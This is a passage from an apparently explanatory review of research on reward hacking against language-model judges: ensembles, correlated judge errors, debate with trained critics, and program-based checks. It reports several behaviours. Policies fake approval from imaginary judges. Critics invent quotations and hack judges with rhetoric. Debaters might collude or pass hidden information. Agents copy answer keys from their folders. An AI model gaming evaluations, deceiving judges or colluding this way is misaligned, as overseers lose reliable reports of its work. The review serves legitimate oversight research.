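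In best-of-N selection with up to 12,500 answers, taking the lowest score and penalising disagreement both prevented over-optimisation, even when the team deliberately mislabelled a quarter of the training comparisons. Taking the plain average did not prevent it with those mislabelled comparisons. In reinforcement learning, the first two methods reduced over-optimisation but stopped it only when combined with a small penalty for drifting from the starting model. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which noticeably lowered its policy's final score.

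Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, reached a less hopeful conclusion using human preference data. They pretrained five base models that differed only in their seeds, then fine-tuned each one five times, which gave 25 reward models per task. Ensembles worked better when their members came from different base models. In one best-of-N test on summaries, the selected summary beat the starting model's summary 90.0% of the time when such an ensemble chose it, 87.3% when the ensemble's members shared a base model, and 85.3% when a single reward model chose it.

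Some exploits raised the scores from every reward model. Policies trained for helpfulness wrote about half of their answers as lists, although only about 8% of the answers in the preference data were lists. Rewarding summaries for general quality doubled their length, while rewarding them for factual consistency made them shorter and stripped out numbers. Eisenstein and colleagues explain that a policy's outputs can move far from the reward models' training examples, into a region where the models all extrapolate in the same wrong way.

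*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) explains both results mathematically. In simplified form, ensemble member i gives an answer the score r + b + eᵢ, where r is the true reward, b is a bias that all members share and eᵢ is the member's own error. If the individual errors are independent and average zero, they cancel out in a large ensemble, and the mean score approaches r + b, which still includes the shared bias.

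Training then magnifies the bias. If λ is the strength of the penalty for drifting from the starting model, the optimal policy multiplies each answer's starting probability by exp(score / λ) and rescales the results to add up to 1. An answer whose score is raised by a bias of b therefore becomes exp(b / λ) times more likely relative to an equally good answer that doesn't benefit, however many members the ensemble has. With b = 1 and λ = 0.5, that factor is about 7.4, and halving λ raises it to about 55.

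### Nine judges and about two votes

The value of a panel depends on how much its members' errors overlap. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured this overlap for nine language models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. The main task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. For example, "A man is playing a guitar on a stage" neither implies nor rules out "The man is a professional musician". For each item, 100 people gave labels, and Kohli counted a judge as wrong when it disagreed with the most common human label.

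The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391. To convert this into an effective number of votes, suppose that k votes each have variance σ² and an average correlation of φ. Their mean has variance σ²[1 + (k − 1)φ] / k, while the mean of n independent votes has variance σ² / n. The two are equal when

n = k / [1 + (k − 1)φ].

For this panel, n = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18. As k grows, n approaches 1 / φ, so a panel of any size with the same average correlation has fewer than about 2.6 effective votes. At that correlation, five judges have 1.95. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, later tested 32 judges on three tasks of this type and found between 1.97 and 2.23 effective votes by the same measure.

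Kohli also simulated how accurate the panel would have been if its members had voted independently. Each simulated judge had the real judge's error rates on easy, medium and hard items, so that shared difficulty would explain as much of the overlap as possible. The first two rows below use the task just described. In the third, judges choose the likelier of two explanations, and in the last they choose the better of two chatbot answers.

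| Test set | Effective votes | Panel | Best single judge | Independent votes (simulated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

On the first three sets, the panel scored 8 to 22 percentage points lower than independent voting would have. It matched its best member on MNLI and did worse than that member on every other set. Even when all nine judges agreed on an MNLI item, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, whereas independent judges would have been wrong about 0.02% of the time.

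More complex ways of combining the votes hardly helped. Kohli tried weighting judges by their accuracy, and a standard method that infers each judge's reliability from the pattern of votes. Neither closed more than 11% of the gap on any test set. A third method, which set the weights using the correlations, closed 21% on RewardBench but did worse than a simple majority vote on AlphaNLI.

Some of these "errors" may be reasonable readings, because the three language tasks include many items on which people disagree. But on the 179 MNLI items where at least 80% of human annotators agreed, the panel still had only 2.67 effective votes. Simulated panels of ten human annotators had between 4.0 and 5.8.

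Correlation of this size changes the error rate of a three-judge panel. The correlation between pairs doesn't determine how often all three err together, so the last column assumes that each wrong answer has its own chance of fooling a judge, drawn from a beta distribution.

| Rule | Wrong answers accepted, independent judges | Wrong answers accepted, error correlation of 0.391 |
|---|---|---|
| One judge | 20% | 20% |
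| Majority of three | 10.4% | 17.4% |
| All three | 0.8% | 6.7% |

Under that assumption, a majority vote removes only about an eighth of the false positives. The unanimous rule still removes two thirds of them, but lets through about eight times as many as it would with independent judges.

### Shared errors and self-preference

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found the same overlap in much larger collections of models, using multiple-choice answers from 71 models on one public leaderboard and 349 on another. When two models on the first leaderboard were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choices. On the second, the figures were 42% and 13%.

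Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did pairs of accurate models from different companies. One model from Google and one from the company Writer, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong. A developer who builds a panel from the most accurate models may therefore be choosing those whose errors overlap most.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in more recent models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. On 305 multiple-choice questions, the majority answer of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model scored 90.5%. At least one model correctly answered 98.4% of the questions, but the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The study tested models on answering questions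 rather than judging answers, but a judge that shares a policy's misconception is likely to accept the resulting error.

Kim and colleagues tested that consequence. They had the most accurate model from each company judge other models' answers by comparing them with its own. Each judge overrated models less accurate than itself because it accepted wrong answers that matched its own, and it often overrated models from its own company the most.

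Judges also tend to favour their own writing, a bias known as self-preference. In one of Verga and colleagues' tests, each model's score was most inflated, relative to human grading, when it judged itself. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) show in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* that using a judge from another company may not be enough to solve this. They measured how similar two models are by how often they agree beyond what their accuracy would predict, counting different wrong answers as disagreement. They had nine judges grade free-text answers without reference answers.

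Goel and colleagues found that every judge gave higher scores to models that resembled it, including models from other families. After they controlled for accuracy, similarity and score still correlated at between 0.35 and 0.65. Qwen2.5-72B, for instance, marked 71% of the answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B as correct but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, even though the Llama model scored higher on a multiple-choice version of the questions (51% against 41%). Goel and colleagues also found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable.

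### Detecting shared errors without labels

When a panel's members agree, they may all be correct or they may share an error. *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026) used a jury of Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and Claude Opus 4.1 to grade thousands of diagnostic answers. The three models agreed so closely that taking the median score offered no clear advantage over the mean. The study also had 300 scores from expert panels, which agreed fairly well with the jury's, although the jury was consistently stricter. Developers often have no human scores to compare with a panel's.

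Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, offer a partial check for shared errors that needs no labels. They show two models pairs of claims of which exactly one is true, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is greater than 72". A model that accepts both claims must be wrong about one, so if both models accept both, they share an error. The fraction of pairs on which this happens is a lower bound on their rate of shared errors.

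The check misses mistakes that are consistent across a claim and its opposite. Suppose that both models accept the false claim in 10 of 100 pairs, and in 6 of those they also accept the true one. The check catches those 6 because the models have accepted two contradictory claims. In the other 4, both models reject the true claim, so their answers look the same as correct agreement. The method also needs claims with a clear opposite, which a long answer to an open question doesn't have.

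With labels, Gorbett and colleagues can calculate the full rate. If two models accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, both accept the same false claim at the rate

p₁p₂ + ρ √[ p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂) ].

Making a panel's models more accurate can help more than making them more diverse. If two models each accept 20% of false claims and the correlation between their errors (ρ) is 0.36, the share of false claims that both accept is 9.8%. Lowering ρ to 0.26 reduces that share to 8.2%. Keeping ρ at 0.36 and lowering each model's error rate to 15% reduces it to 6.8%.

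Their measurements on 15 open models follow this pattern. They read each model's opinion with a probe, a simple classifier that takes the model's internal activations as input. With one type of probe, pairing models from different families instead of the same one lowered the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the rate of shared false acceptance fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, the correlation also fell, but the rate rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%.

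### Four meanings of "independent"

In most of this evidence, independence means using a different model family, which seems to help only a little. In Kohli's panel, the average error correlation was about 0.44 for two models from the same family and 0.39 for two from different families. The three most correlated pairs were all from different families, and Claude and Gemini had the highest correlation (0.60).

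Independence can also mean that each reviewer starts in a fresh context, without seeing the policy's private reasoning or the other reviewers' opinions. This should stop one reviewer's mistake from influencing the next, as the accepted cheats influenced Vaid's agents. But the judges in Kohli's and Li and colleagues' panels already answered separately, and their errors were still correlated. Neither experiment included judges that could see one another's votes, so neither measured how much separation helps. Changing the prompt's wording, the order of the labels or the sampling temperature barely changed Kohli's effective number of votes. When Li and colleagues reordered the options, the judges changed some of their answers, but the new answers were still more closely related than they would have been if the judges had changed them independently.

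A reviewer may instead have different information, such as the source that an answer cites or the result of running its code. The judges in each of these panels worked from the same material, so the studies did not measure how much different information reduces shared errors. Zhao and colleagues' experiment with empty answers suggests that the effect could be large, since hiding the question from a single judge removed nearly all of its false acceptances in mathematics. Manrique and colleagues also expect giving models authoritative legal sources to help more than polling additional models, but they tested every model without sources.

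Reviewers may also differ in method. Asking Kohli's judges to reason step by step lowered the effective number of votes from 2.18 to 1.94. Gorbett and colleagues found that pairs of probes shared fewer errors than pairs of written verdicts (9.1% of false claims against 13.3%), but only because the probes were more accurate. The probes' errors were at least as correlated as those of the written verdicts. This comparison doesn't show how well a probe would complement a written verdict, a pairing closer to what advocates of mixed methods propose.

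### What a panel still adds

One can accept these measurements and still prefer a panel to a single judge, because correlation reduces the benefit of voting without removing it. Kohli's nine judges averaged 67.5% on MNLI, while the panel scored 72.0%. The majority vote on Colombian law beat 11 of the 15 models. The best single judge is a demanding comparison, because a developer needs labelled answers to identify it, and it can change from task to task.

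A panel also reduces the effect of each member's biases, including its preference for its own writing. Verga and colleagues measured how far each judge's accuracy scores for different models differed from human scores. These differences varied least for the panel, with a standard deviation of 2.2 points across models, compared with 6.1 for GPT-3.5 alone. If only one judge in three overrates headings and bullet points, the panel's average score rises by a third as much as that judge's, and a majority vote may not change.

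Selecting judges carefully can increase the benefit of a panel. Li and colleagues started with panels of the five or seven most accurate judges and replaced at most two members. In all eight cases they found a panel that was both more accurate and more diverse. The new members ranked between 15th and 32nd in accuracy and replaced judges from the top six whose errors largely duplicated those of other members. The panel's effective size rose by 25% to 56% on a measure that also accounts for which wrong label a judge chose. Accuracy rose by only 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points, and the search required items with known answers.

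These comparisons all use answers that nobody had optimised against the panel. (The later discussion of judges that work out their own answers covers a harder test, training a policy against judges from three families.) The experiments with reward models suggest that it matters which models supply the reward. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained a policy against one reward model, the models' scores for its answers increasingly diverged, so the other models' scores could have served as a warning. When the whole ensemble supplied the reward, the policy found answers that every member overrated. A developer with several good judges may therefore gain more by keeping one out of the reward and watching for disagreement than by including them all.

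## Setting an opposing critic against the answer

Panel members all do the same job, and none is rewarded for finding a fault the others missed. Training can instead give a critic a direct incentive to find faults. In debate training, the critic's reward is the share of the judge's votes that the policy loses, so the reward is highest when the judge rejects the answer.

A policy trained against a fixed judge can try thousands of answers until it finds an error that the judge always makes, and the judge is not updated to correct it. A critic trained alongside the policy keeps learning, and once an exploit becomes common, the critic is rewarded for exposing it. If one model plays both parts, the critic also gains whatever skill the policy gains. The critic makes the judge's task easier too, because the judge only has to decide whether a particular objection holds instead of searching a long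 answer for errors.

Suppose that, without a critic, a judge accepts a correct solution 80% of the time and a persuasive wrong one 90% of the time, so training favours the wrong one. If a critic points out the false step, the judge might accept the correct solution 70% of the time and the wrong one 20%. Training then favours the correct solution, even though both rewards have fallen.

### Debate as a game

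The idea comes from *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018). Two agents play a zero-sum game in which they answer a question and take turns making short statements, and a human judge picks the winner. The proposal depends on the assumption that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". For a critic, this means that a flaw must be easier to point out than to hide. Irving and colleagues say that only experiments can show whether this holds in a given setting. If it does, they hope that training will settle into a state where both agents tell the truth as convincingly as they can.

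One of their examples shows why a weak judge might be enough. Suppose an agent claims that there are 78,500 prime numbers below one million, when there are 78,498. It must also state the count for each half of the range. The two counts have to add up to the total, so at least one is wrong. The opponent picks a half with a wrong count, and the agent must then split that half in the same way. After about 20 halvings the dispute concerns a single number, and the judge only has to check whether that number is prime.

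In the idealised version, a judge limited to polynomial-time computation can settle any problem in PSPACE, the problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. Without the opponent, it can settle only problems in NP, whose solutions are quick to check. Irving and colleagues offer this as an analogy, since real models don't play perfectly. The example with primes also depends on every false total containing a smaller false total that somebody can find, and an argument in ordinary language may not break down that way.

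### Training against a weaker judge

Kenton and colleagues tested the idea with reinforcement learning. A model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class served as both policy and critic under different prompts, and the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite served as a fixed judge. The problems resembled those of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a school competition whose answers a program can check. The team used the correct answers to supply the reward in one comparison run, and otherwise only for measurement. The judge could solve about 67% of the held-out problems itself. The policy started slightly below that level and soon exceeded it.

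The policy wrote a solution, and the critic wrote an objection to it without seeing the policy's private reasoning. The judge then read both and voted eight times on whether the final answer was correct. As before, if six of the eight votes favoured the policy, it earned 0.75 and the critic earned 0.25, before any penalties for bad formatting or excessive length. About half of each training batch trained the model as a policy and the rest trained it as a critic.

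Kenton and colleagues tracked the judge's reliability with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth. In the earlier table of 1,000 answers, training lowers the judge's coefficient from 0.85 to 0.18. They found that without a critic, the coefficient fell steadily during training, and accuracy peaked and then declined while the reward kept rising. With a critic, the coefficient held up for much longer, and accuracy levelled off near its peak.

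| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on held-out problems | Training runs |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% | 3 |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% | 4 |
| Correct answers | 77.3% | 1 |

The critic therefore recovered

(74.74 − 72.63) / (77.30 − 72.63) = 2.11 / 4.67,

or about 45%, of the gap between the judge's rewards and true ones. This figure is fragile. It rests on a single run with true rewards, and if the baseline's peak had been half a point higher, it would have been 39%. The four debate runs also differed in their word limits or prompts. Kenton and colleagues put the probability that debate has the higher peak at 99.87%, but warn that this is overconfident because it treats several answers to the same problem as independent.

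The plateau is more useful than the two extra points because a developer without an answer key can't know to stop the baseline run when its accuracy peaks at 72.6%.

Without a critic, the policy also learned to add remarks to its solutions as if the judge or an opponent had already approved them. These remarks appeared in about 90% of its solutions by 30% of the way through training, and in nearly all of them by 60%. In one problem, a secretary always types the top letter of a pile, to which letters 1 to 9 are added in order during the day. The secretary has typed letter 8 by lunch, and the question is how many typing orders are possible after lunch. The policy answered 128 because it assumed that the secretary always types letter 9 first after lunch. But the secretary may have typed letter 9 already, or it may arrive later in the afternoon, so the correct answer is 704. The real judge accepted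 the policy's solution, which included a description of an imaginary opponent who could find no flaws and an imaginary judge who found the logic clean.

With a critic, this impersonation disappeared, although the policy still took shortcuts and occasionally declared a problem flawed. In one debate, the policy had to minimise an expression whose variables were the roots of a cubic equation. The critic pointed out in fewer than 100 words that the cubic has only one real root at the supposed minimum, but the problem requires three, and the judge rejected the solution.

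Simpler changes to the baseline failed. Having the judge choose the better of two solutions led to faster hacking, and making the policy write in short numbered steps lowered its accuracy. In preliminary runs, frozen critics, which did not train with the policy, did no better than no critic.

Kenton and colleagues also found that learning to convince a judge carries over to new problems more easily than learning mathematics does. With true rewards, performance was much better on the training problems than on held-out ones, especially when the team cut the training set to a fifth. The gap was much smaller with the judge's rewards. They attribute this to a judge's errors being similar across questions, while mathematical skills are more specific. If so, a policy could learn to exploit the judge on a few questions and then do so everywhere.

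### A weaker judge and an extra round

In another experiment, the team turned off the judge's private reasoning and limited its replies to fewer than fifty words, so that it could hardly solve the problems itself. Both the judge's reliability and the policy's accuracy were worst without a critic, better with one, and best when the policy could also reply to the critic's objection. With that extra round, the policy was almost as accurate under the weakened judge as under the normal judge with a single critique. In preliminary runs, the extra round did not help the normal judge.

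The arguments were poor. Against the weakened judge, the critic mostly invented quotations or falsely claimed that the policy had misread the question. The policy replied in capitals and accused the critic. This extra round didn't make the debaters more honest, but it made the judge's verdicts more reliable because the judge paid more attention to the mathematics.

Rewards also overrode instructions. When Kenton and colleagues prompted the policy to give convincing wrong answers, it initially did so, but training raised its peak accuracy to a level similar to that of an ordinarily prompted policy. Training also overrode a good instruction, which told the critic to act as an "honest broker" and confirm correct solutions. By late training, the critic rarely conceded that a solution was correct. The team says a prompt is a mild test of misalignment, because deception may be harder to train out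 of a model that has learned it.

### When the critic hacks the judge

A critic rewarded for every rejection is also rewarded when the judge rejects a correct answer. In preliminary runs without word limits, the critiques grew much longer and the critic soon won on almost every problem, because the judge was biased towards long arguments. Kenton and colleagues report that the policy's accuracy collapsed. In the earlier example, it is as if the judge's acceptance rate had fallen to 2% for both the correct and the wrong solution, leaving the policy no reason to prefer either.

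The critic has an advantage because it sees the solution before it writes, whereas the policy must prepare for every possible objection. Kenton and colleagues think a hacked judge is the default outcome of debate training with current models unless something restrains the players.

They restrained the critic by limiting each critique to 50, 100 or 150 words. The prompt stated the limit, and the penalty for exceeding it grew with the excess. The critic could still reason privately at any length. Training was stable at all three limits, although at 150 words the critic became more aggressive and occasionally dominated. Some subtle errors take more than 150 words to explain, so the limit can suppress good objections along with padding. Even with the limit, critics still resorted to rhetoric, using bold type and capitals and insisting that a solution contained a catastrophic flaw.

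Kenton and colleagues compare the critic to a motivated defence attorney, who may argue a weak case as strongly as possible. They can tolerate a lying critic because only the policy's first answer is kept after training. The method works as long as the critic's lies hurt wrong answers more than correct ones. A developer would notice a critic that wins every time, but without an answer key might miss one that wins too often against correct answers.

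A further experiment suggests that the judge was part of the problem. The team froze the policy and trained critics using the correct answers. A critic rewarded for classifying solutions learned to do it reasonably well, but one rewarded for convincing the judge of the right verdict improved only slowly, perhaps because the judge was too hard to sway or its votes were too noisy.

In a concurrent experiment, which Kenton and colleagues contrast with their own, the critic learned to hack the judge while the policy still improved. Qwen3-30B-A3B served as both policy and critic, trained on the harder problems from MATH. With the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B as judge, accuracy rose further with a critic than without one. But after about 50 steps, the judge increasingly rejected correct solutions because the critic had learned to attack every solution in harsh, emotive language. In the four-turn version,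 the critic would first agree that the solution looked correct, then denounce it in the last turn, when the policy could no longer reply. A stronger judge slowed this pattern but didn't prevent it.

The policy could still learn because training depends on relative rewards. If the judge accepts 20% of correct solutions and 5% of wrong ones, it rejects most correct solutions, but they still receive four times as much reward on average. This difference could vanish in a longer run, as it apparently did when Kenton and colleagues removed the word limits.

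Kenton and colleagues attribute the contrast largely to the difficulty of the problems. The Qwen3 model in the other experiment could already solve most of its problems, so that team had to restrict the model's reasoning to leave room for improvement. If a policy solves nine problems in ten, an honest critic can win at most one case in ten, and any further reward must come from attacking correct solutions. Harder problems give the critic more real errors to find. But difficulty can't be the whole explanation, because the unrestricted critic also took over on Kenton and colleagues' harder problems. The other experiment allowed up to 768 tokens per turn, several times the length of a 150-word critique, and its weaker judge was probably easier to sway. Speaking last can't explain the difference on its own, since the critic also spoke last in Kenton and colleagues' main experiment.

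### When a critique helps without training

A developer can test part of this before a training run by checking whether a critique improves the judge's verdicts. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) did so in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, using programming problems and ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual grid puzzles. A strong model wrote an answer, the same model, acting as critic, agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker model judged the answer. In the baseline, the strong model only defended its answer.

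Their measure, macro-F1, gives equal weight to how well the judge identifies correct answers and how well it identifies wrong ones. The last two columns show how often the judge had worked through the answer for itself when it reached a correct verdict.

| Strong model and judge | Task | Gain from the critic (points) | Judge checked, no critic | Judge checked, with critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 14.0 | 99% | 98% |
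| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | 1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

(The first gain falls to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt for the judge. The last two are statistically indistinguishable from zero.)

In the three successful pairings, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's objection as testimony instead of checking it. Because these two conditions held or failed together in all five pairings, the experiment can't show how much each contributes. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), an updated account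 that adds a mathematics test, describes the dividing line between success and failure as a minimum level of capability in the judge.

Where the critic helped, it mainly stopped the judge from accepting wrong answers. The false-positive rate fell by 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points, while the rate of wrongly rejected answers barely changed. A single critique produced nearly all the gain, and further rounds of argument added nothing measurable. This agrees with Kenton and colleagues' result for their normal judge.

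The research group Arcadia Alignment used best-of-N selection in 2026 as a cheap substitute for debate training. In the main experiments, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions to each question, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 replies to each critique, which cost about $500 per question. A weaker open model acted as judge. The group could then strengthen either side by selecting its most successful texts.

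On programming problems, choosing the solution the judge rated highest lowered accuracy. Adding an ordinary critique reversed this and also helped with formal proofs, but choosing the most damaging of ten critiques added almost nothing on average. Letting the policy reply raised accuracy on programming problems and grid puzzles but lowered it on formal proofs. The main experiments covered only 28 questions. The models also wrote without private reasoning, so critics often raised several false objections before reaching a real one.

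These accuracy figures don't show whether a correct verdict rests on a correct critique, and in one of the group's examples of a successful critique, it did not. The question concerned the average number of steps a random walk on a star-shaped graph needs to visit every point, and the policy proposed a formula. The critic tested the formula on a centre with two tips, each one step away. The formula gives 6, the critic claimed that the correct value was 4, and the judge's confidence in the solution fell to zero. The correct value is 5. The first step reaches one tip, and each later attempt to reach the other takes two steps and succeeds half the time, which adds 4 on average. The judge was right to reject the formula, but the critic's value of 4 would also have counted against a correct one.

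Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) note in *FindTheFlaws* that research on oversight has mostly measured whether the judge's verdict is right, and far less often whether the judge identified the real flaw. They provide datasets in which experts have marked the errors, including arguments that correctly conclude that a program is faulty but identify the wrong fault. A check that the stated flaw exists, like the one Shao and colleagues used for proofs, would penalise such arguments.

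### Letting an outside check settle the objection

*RLAC* (2025) builds this kind of check into the critic's reward. The critic names one criterion that the answer probably fails, and an outside validator decides whether it does. The critic receives 1 and the policy 0 if the answer fails, and the reverse if it passes. The critic therefore gets no reward for a long or forceful objection unless the validator confirms it.

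In one task, the policy writes a short biography and the critic picks a claim, such as a birth year, for a fact-checking tool to compare with Wikipedia. In programming, the critic proposes a test case and the validator runs the code on it. The method relies on an answer being fully correct only if it meets the criterion it is most likely to fail. If a biography contains 30 claims and one is false, a critic that picks the false one reduces the number of checks from 30 to one. If the critic picks a true claim instead, the policy isn't penalised for the false one.

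In eight-sentence biographies written by Qwen3-8B, the share of correct claims rose from 65.3% to 88.9%. Training that checked every claim reached 86.7% and used 5.7 times as many checks. In programming, the method slightly outperformed training on full sets of tests, averaging 53.2 against 52.3 with one starting model and 56.6 against 55.9 with another. It ran about 192,000 test cases during training, compared with 7.86 million for training on the full sets.

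The policy learned to evade a frozen critic, one that didn't train with it. In programming, the share of the frozen critic's tests that exposed real errors fell from 42.3% to 33.9% over three rounds, while a trained critic's share stayed above 39%. When the smaller Qwen3-4B wrote biographies, factual precision was slightly higher with a frozen critic (82.5%) than with a trained one (81.7%), but this was because the policy made fewer claims. Its biographies averaged 17.8 correct facts with the frozen critic, compared with 21.6 with the trained critic and 19.6 before training.

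These results support Kenton and colleagues' finding that the critic has to be trained too. Arcadia Alignment found almost no benefit from a stronger critic, but its method selects from answers the policy already writes. The group acknowledges that the method can't reproduce a policy that gradually learns to avoid a critic's most common objections on every question.

The validator remains essential. When *RLAC* replaced its decisions with random ones, factual precision fell slightly below that of the untrained model. The method therefore suits claims and programs that a validator outside the debate can test. It is less useful for assessing whether a summary emphasises the right points or a research plan shows good judgement, the kinds of task that led developers to use language-model judges.

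### Whether a critic with the same weights is independent

In all these experiments, the critic was either the same model as the policy or started as a copy of it. The critic is hardly independent by the standards used for panels, because its errors are likely to overlap with the policy's even more than two different models' errors overlap with each other.

The opposed incentive gives the critic a reason to look for errors that the policy had no reason to find. This can help because models often recognise mistakes that they would make themselves. In Elasky and colleagues' experiments, models that solved 60% to 74% of the problems correctly judged 76% to 91% of proposed answers. A critic can use that extra ability to raise objections, but it can't name a flaw that it can't recognise, whatever its incentive. Each judge in these experiments also came from the same model family as its critic,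 so the results don't show whether a critic from another family would find different flaws.

Sharing weights lets the critic improve with the policy without storing a second model, but training one role can interfere with the other. Kenton and colleagues also reduced the learning rate to a quarter to keep the two-player training stable, so debate took longer to reach its peak.

Debate also rewards debaters only for winning. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) shows mathematically that a debater can often choose among several winning arguments and use that choice to convey other information to the judge. This matters more when people read the debate and act on it than when developers discard the debate after training and keep only the policy's first answer.

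Two copies of one model might also collude to fool the judge. The game is zero-sum, so they can't both gain reward by colluding, but they might still do it if the model has goals outside the game. Kenton and colleagues accept that debate gives an accurate signal only if both sides are trying as hard as they can to win. They therefore propose starting debate training with models that don't yet collude, and only later using full debates to catch bad behaviour after deployment.

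## Tests, audits and monitors outside the judge's verdict

The fifth defence takes part of the decision away from language models. A better rubric, a panel or a critic still leaves the final decision to a language model, so the policy can hack the reward just by influencing what that model reads.

The argument for adding checks outside the judge's verdict is that different kinds of check fail in different ways. A confident tone or an invented usage policy can raise a judge's score, but neither makes a faulty program run. Code that returns memorised test values passes the tests, but a judge reading it can see the trick. An exploit that works on one check usually fails on the other, so the model being trained has to find an answer that satisfies both. A sandbox, an isolated environment without stored files or internet access, removes some exploits entirely, because an agent can't copy an answer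 key it can't open. If a check doesn't affect the reward, training puts no pressure on the model to satisfy it. On this view, developers should keep their judges, since programs can't assess meaning, but they shouldn't rely on any model's verdict alone.

### The judge as an adviser

Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, defends this view with several months of experience in reviewing contracts, compliance documents and code. One model, the optimiser, repeatedly rewrote the prompt of an agent or a judge, and the system kept the versions that scored best. The models' weights never changed, so all the pressure came from selection. The paper sorts the failures into four classes (it counts eleven failures, although the list has twelve entries):

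- Judge bias. A judge gave 4 out of 5 for robustness to code that never released its memory. A human expert gave it 1.
- Faults in the scoring software. The optimiser replaced a judge's whole rubric with a placeholder, and the judge stopped returning ratings. The software filled each gap with a 3, which happened to be closer to the human average than the original ratings, so the system adopted the gutted prompt.
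- Wrong reference labels. A loading error labelled a contract without its required tax clauses as compliant. The optimiser then deleted the tax rules from the agent's prompt.
- Reward hacking. Agents found old results in their working folders and copied the expected answers. They scored 100% on 47 contract cases, but 68.1% in a sandbox.

In another case of reward hacking, a judge compared the agent's reasons with a human reviewer's and gave too much weight to certain terms. The optimiser had the agent begin every rationale with a fixed preamble full of those terms. The pass rate for reasoning rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, while the agent's precision in finding defects didn't change.

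Tuning the judge caused a similar problem. A judge tuned on 15 code directories matched the reference scores on 80% of them, but on only 51.9% of the full set of 54 repositories. If the 54 include the original 15, the judge matched 16 of the other 39, or 41%. Overfitting may not explain the whole drop, because engineers had scored only 15 of the 54 and a model calibrated to their scores had labelled the rest. Rewriting the judge's instructions four times never raised agreement above the initial 46.3%. The only change that helped was making the judge write its reasons before its score.

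Wahi proposes five layers of protection, all enforced by code and configuration:

1. Agents run in a sandbox, without tools or old results.
2. Separate models diagnose failures, draft changes and review the drafts. None of them can apply a change.
3. Programs limit the number of edits, search for instructions to open files or run commands, and confirm that the output format is intact. The reviewing model can't overrule a rejection.
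4. The system sets aside some cases that the optimiser never sees.
5. Each test set contains a canary, a case that no honest agent can pass, so a perfect score reveals a leak.

The idea for the canary came from a mistake in one of the 47 contract cases. The case required the agent to report a full stop in a standard preamble as a fatal violation, and the agents that passed it had read the answer key.

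Over about fifty rounds of optimisation, the system logged 13 rejections or reversals. Six were of changes that the reviewing model had approved but that lowered the pass rate, once from 88.9% to 33.3%. Those six are good evidence for measuring a change's effects instead of relying on a model's assessment of it. The total is less impressive because it includes two drafts that broke limits the optimiser had not been given, and the gutted prompt, which the paper says a person caught after the system had adopted it. There was also no comparison run without the layers.

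The layers offer little protection against the preamble of terms the judge favours. The preamble breaks no formatting rule, and it also raises the pass rate on held-out cases if the same judge grades them. Su's policy likewise appeared to improve on new questions because GPT-4o graded both those and the training questions. New questions can reveal memorised answers, but detecting an exploit of the judge requires a different measure, such as the agent's precision in finding defects.

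### What programs miss

Policies can exploit programs as well. Gupta and Joshi conclude that a program's errors depend on what it tests. Programs that match answers against a key err mostly by rejecting correct answers, whereas unit tests, which run code on sample inputs, tend to err by accepting wrong code. In one study they cite, an attacker looked for patches that were known to be wrong but passed the tests, and found one for 28.5% of the tasks sampled from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software repairs. In another, policies had to find a rule that explained some labelled examples, but the program checked only the labels. One trained model listed the labels instead of giving a rule on up to 74% of the hard tasks.

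Held-out tests can reveal some of these tricks. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gives coding agents visible tests that try each feature separately, and holds back tests that combine the features. A working program should pass both, so the gap between the two pass rates is used to measure hacking. Every leading agent mastered the visible tests, but the gap persisted and was larger for smaller models.

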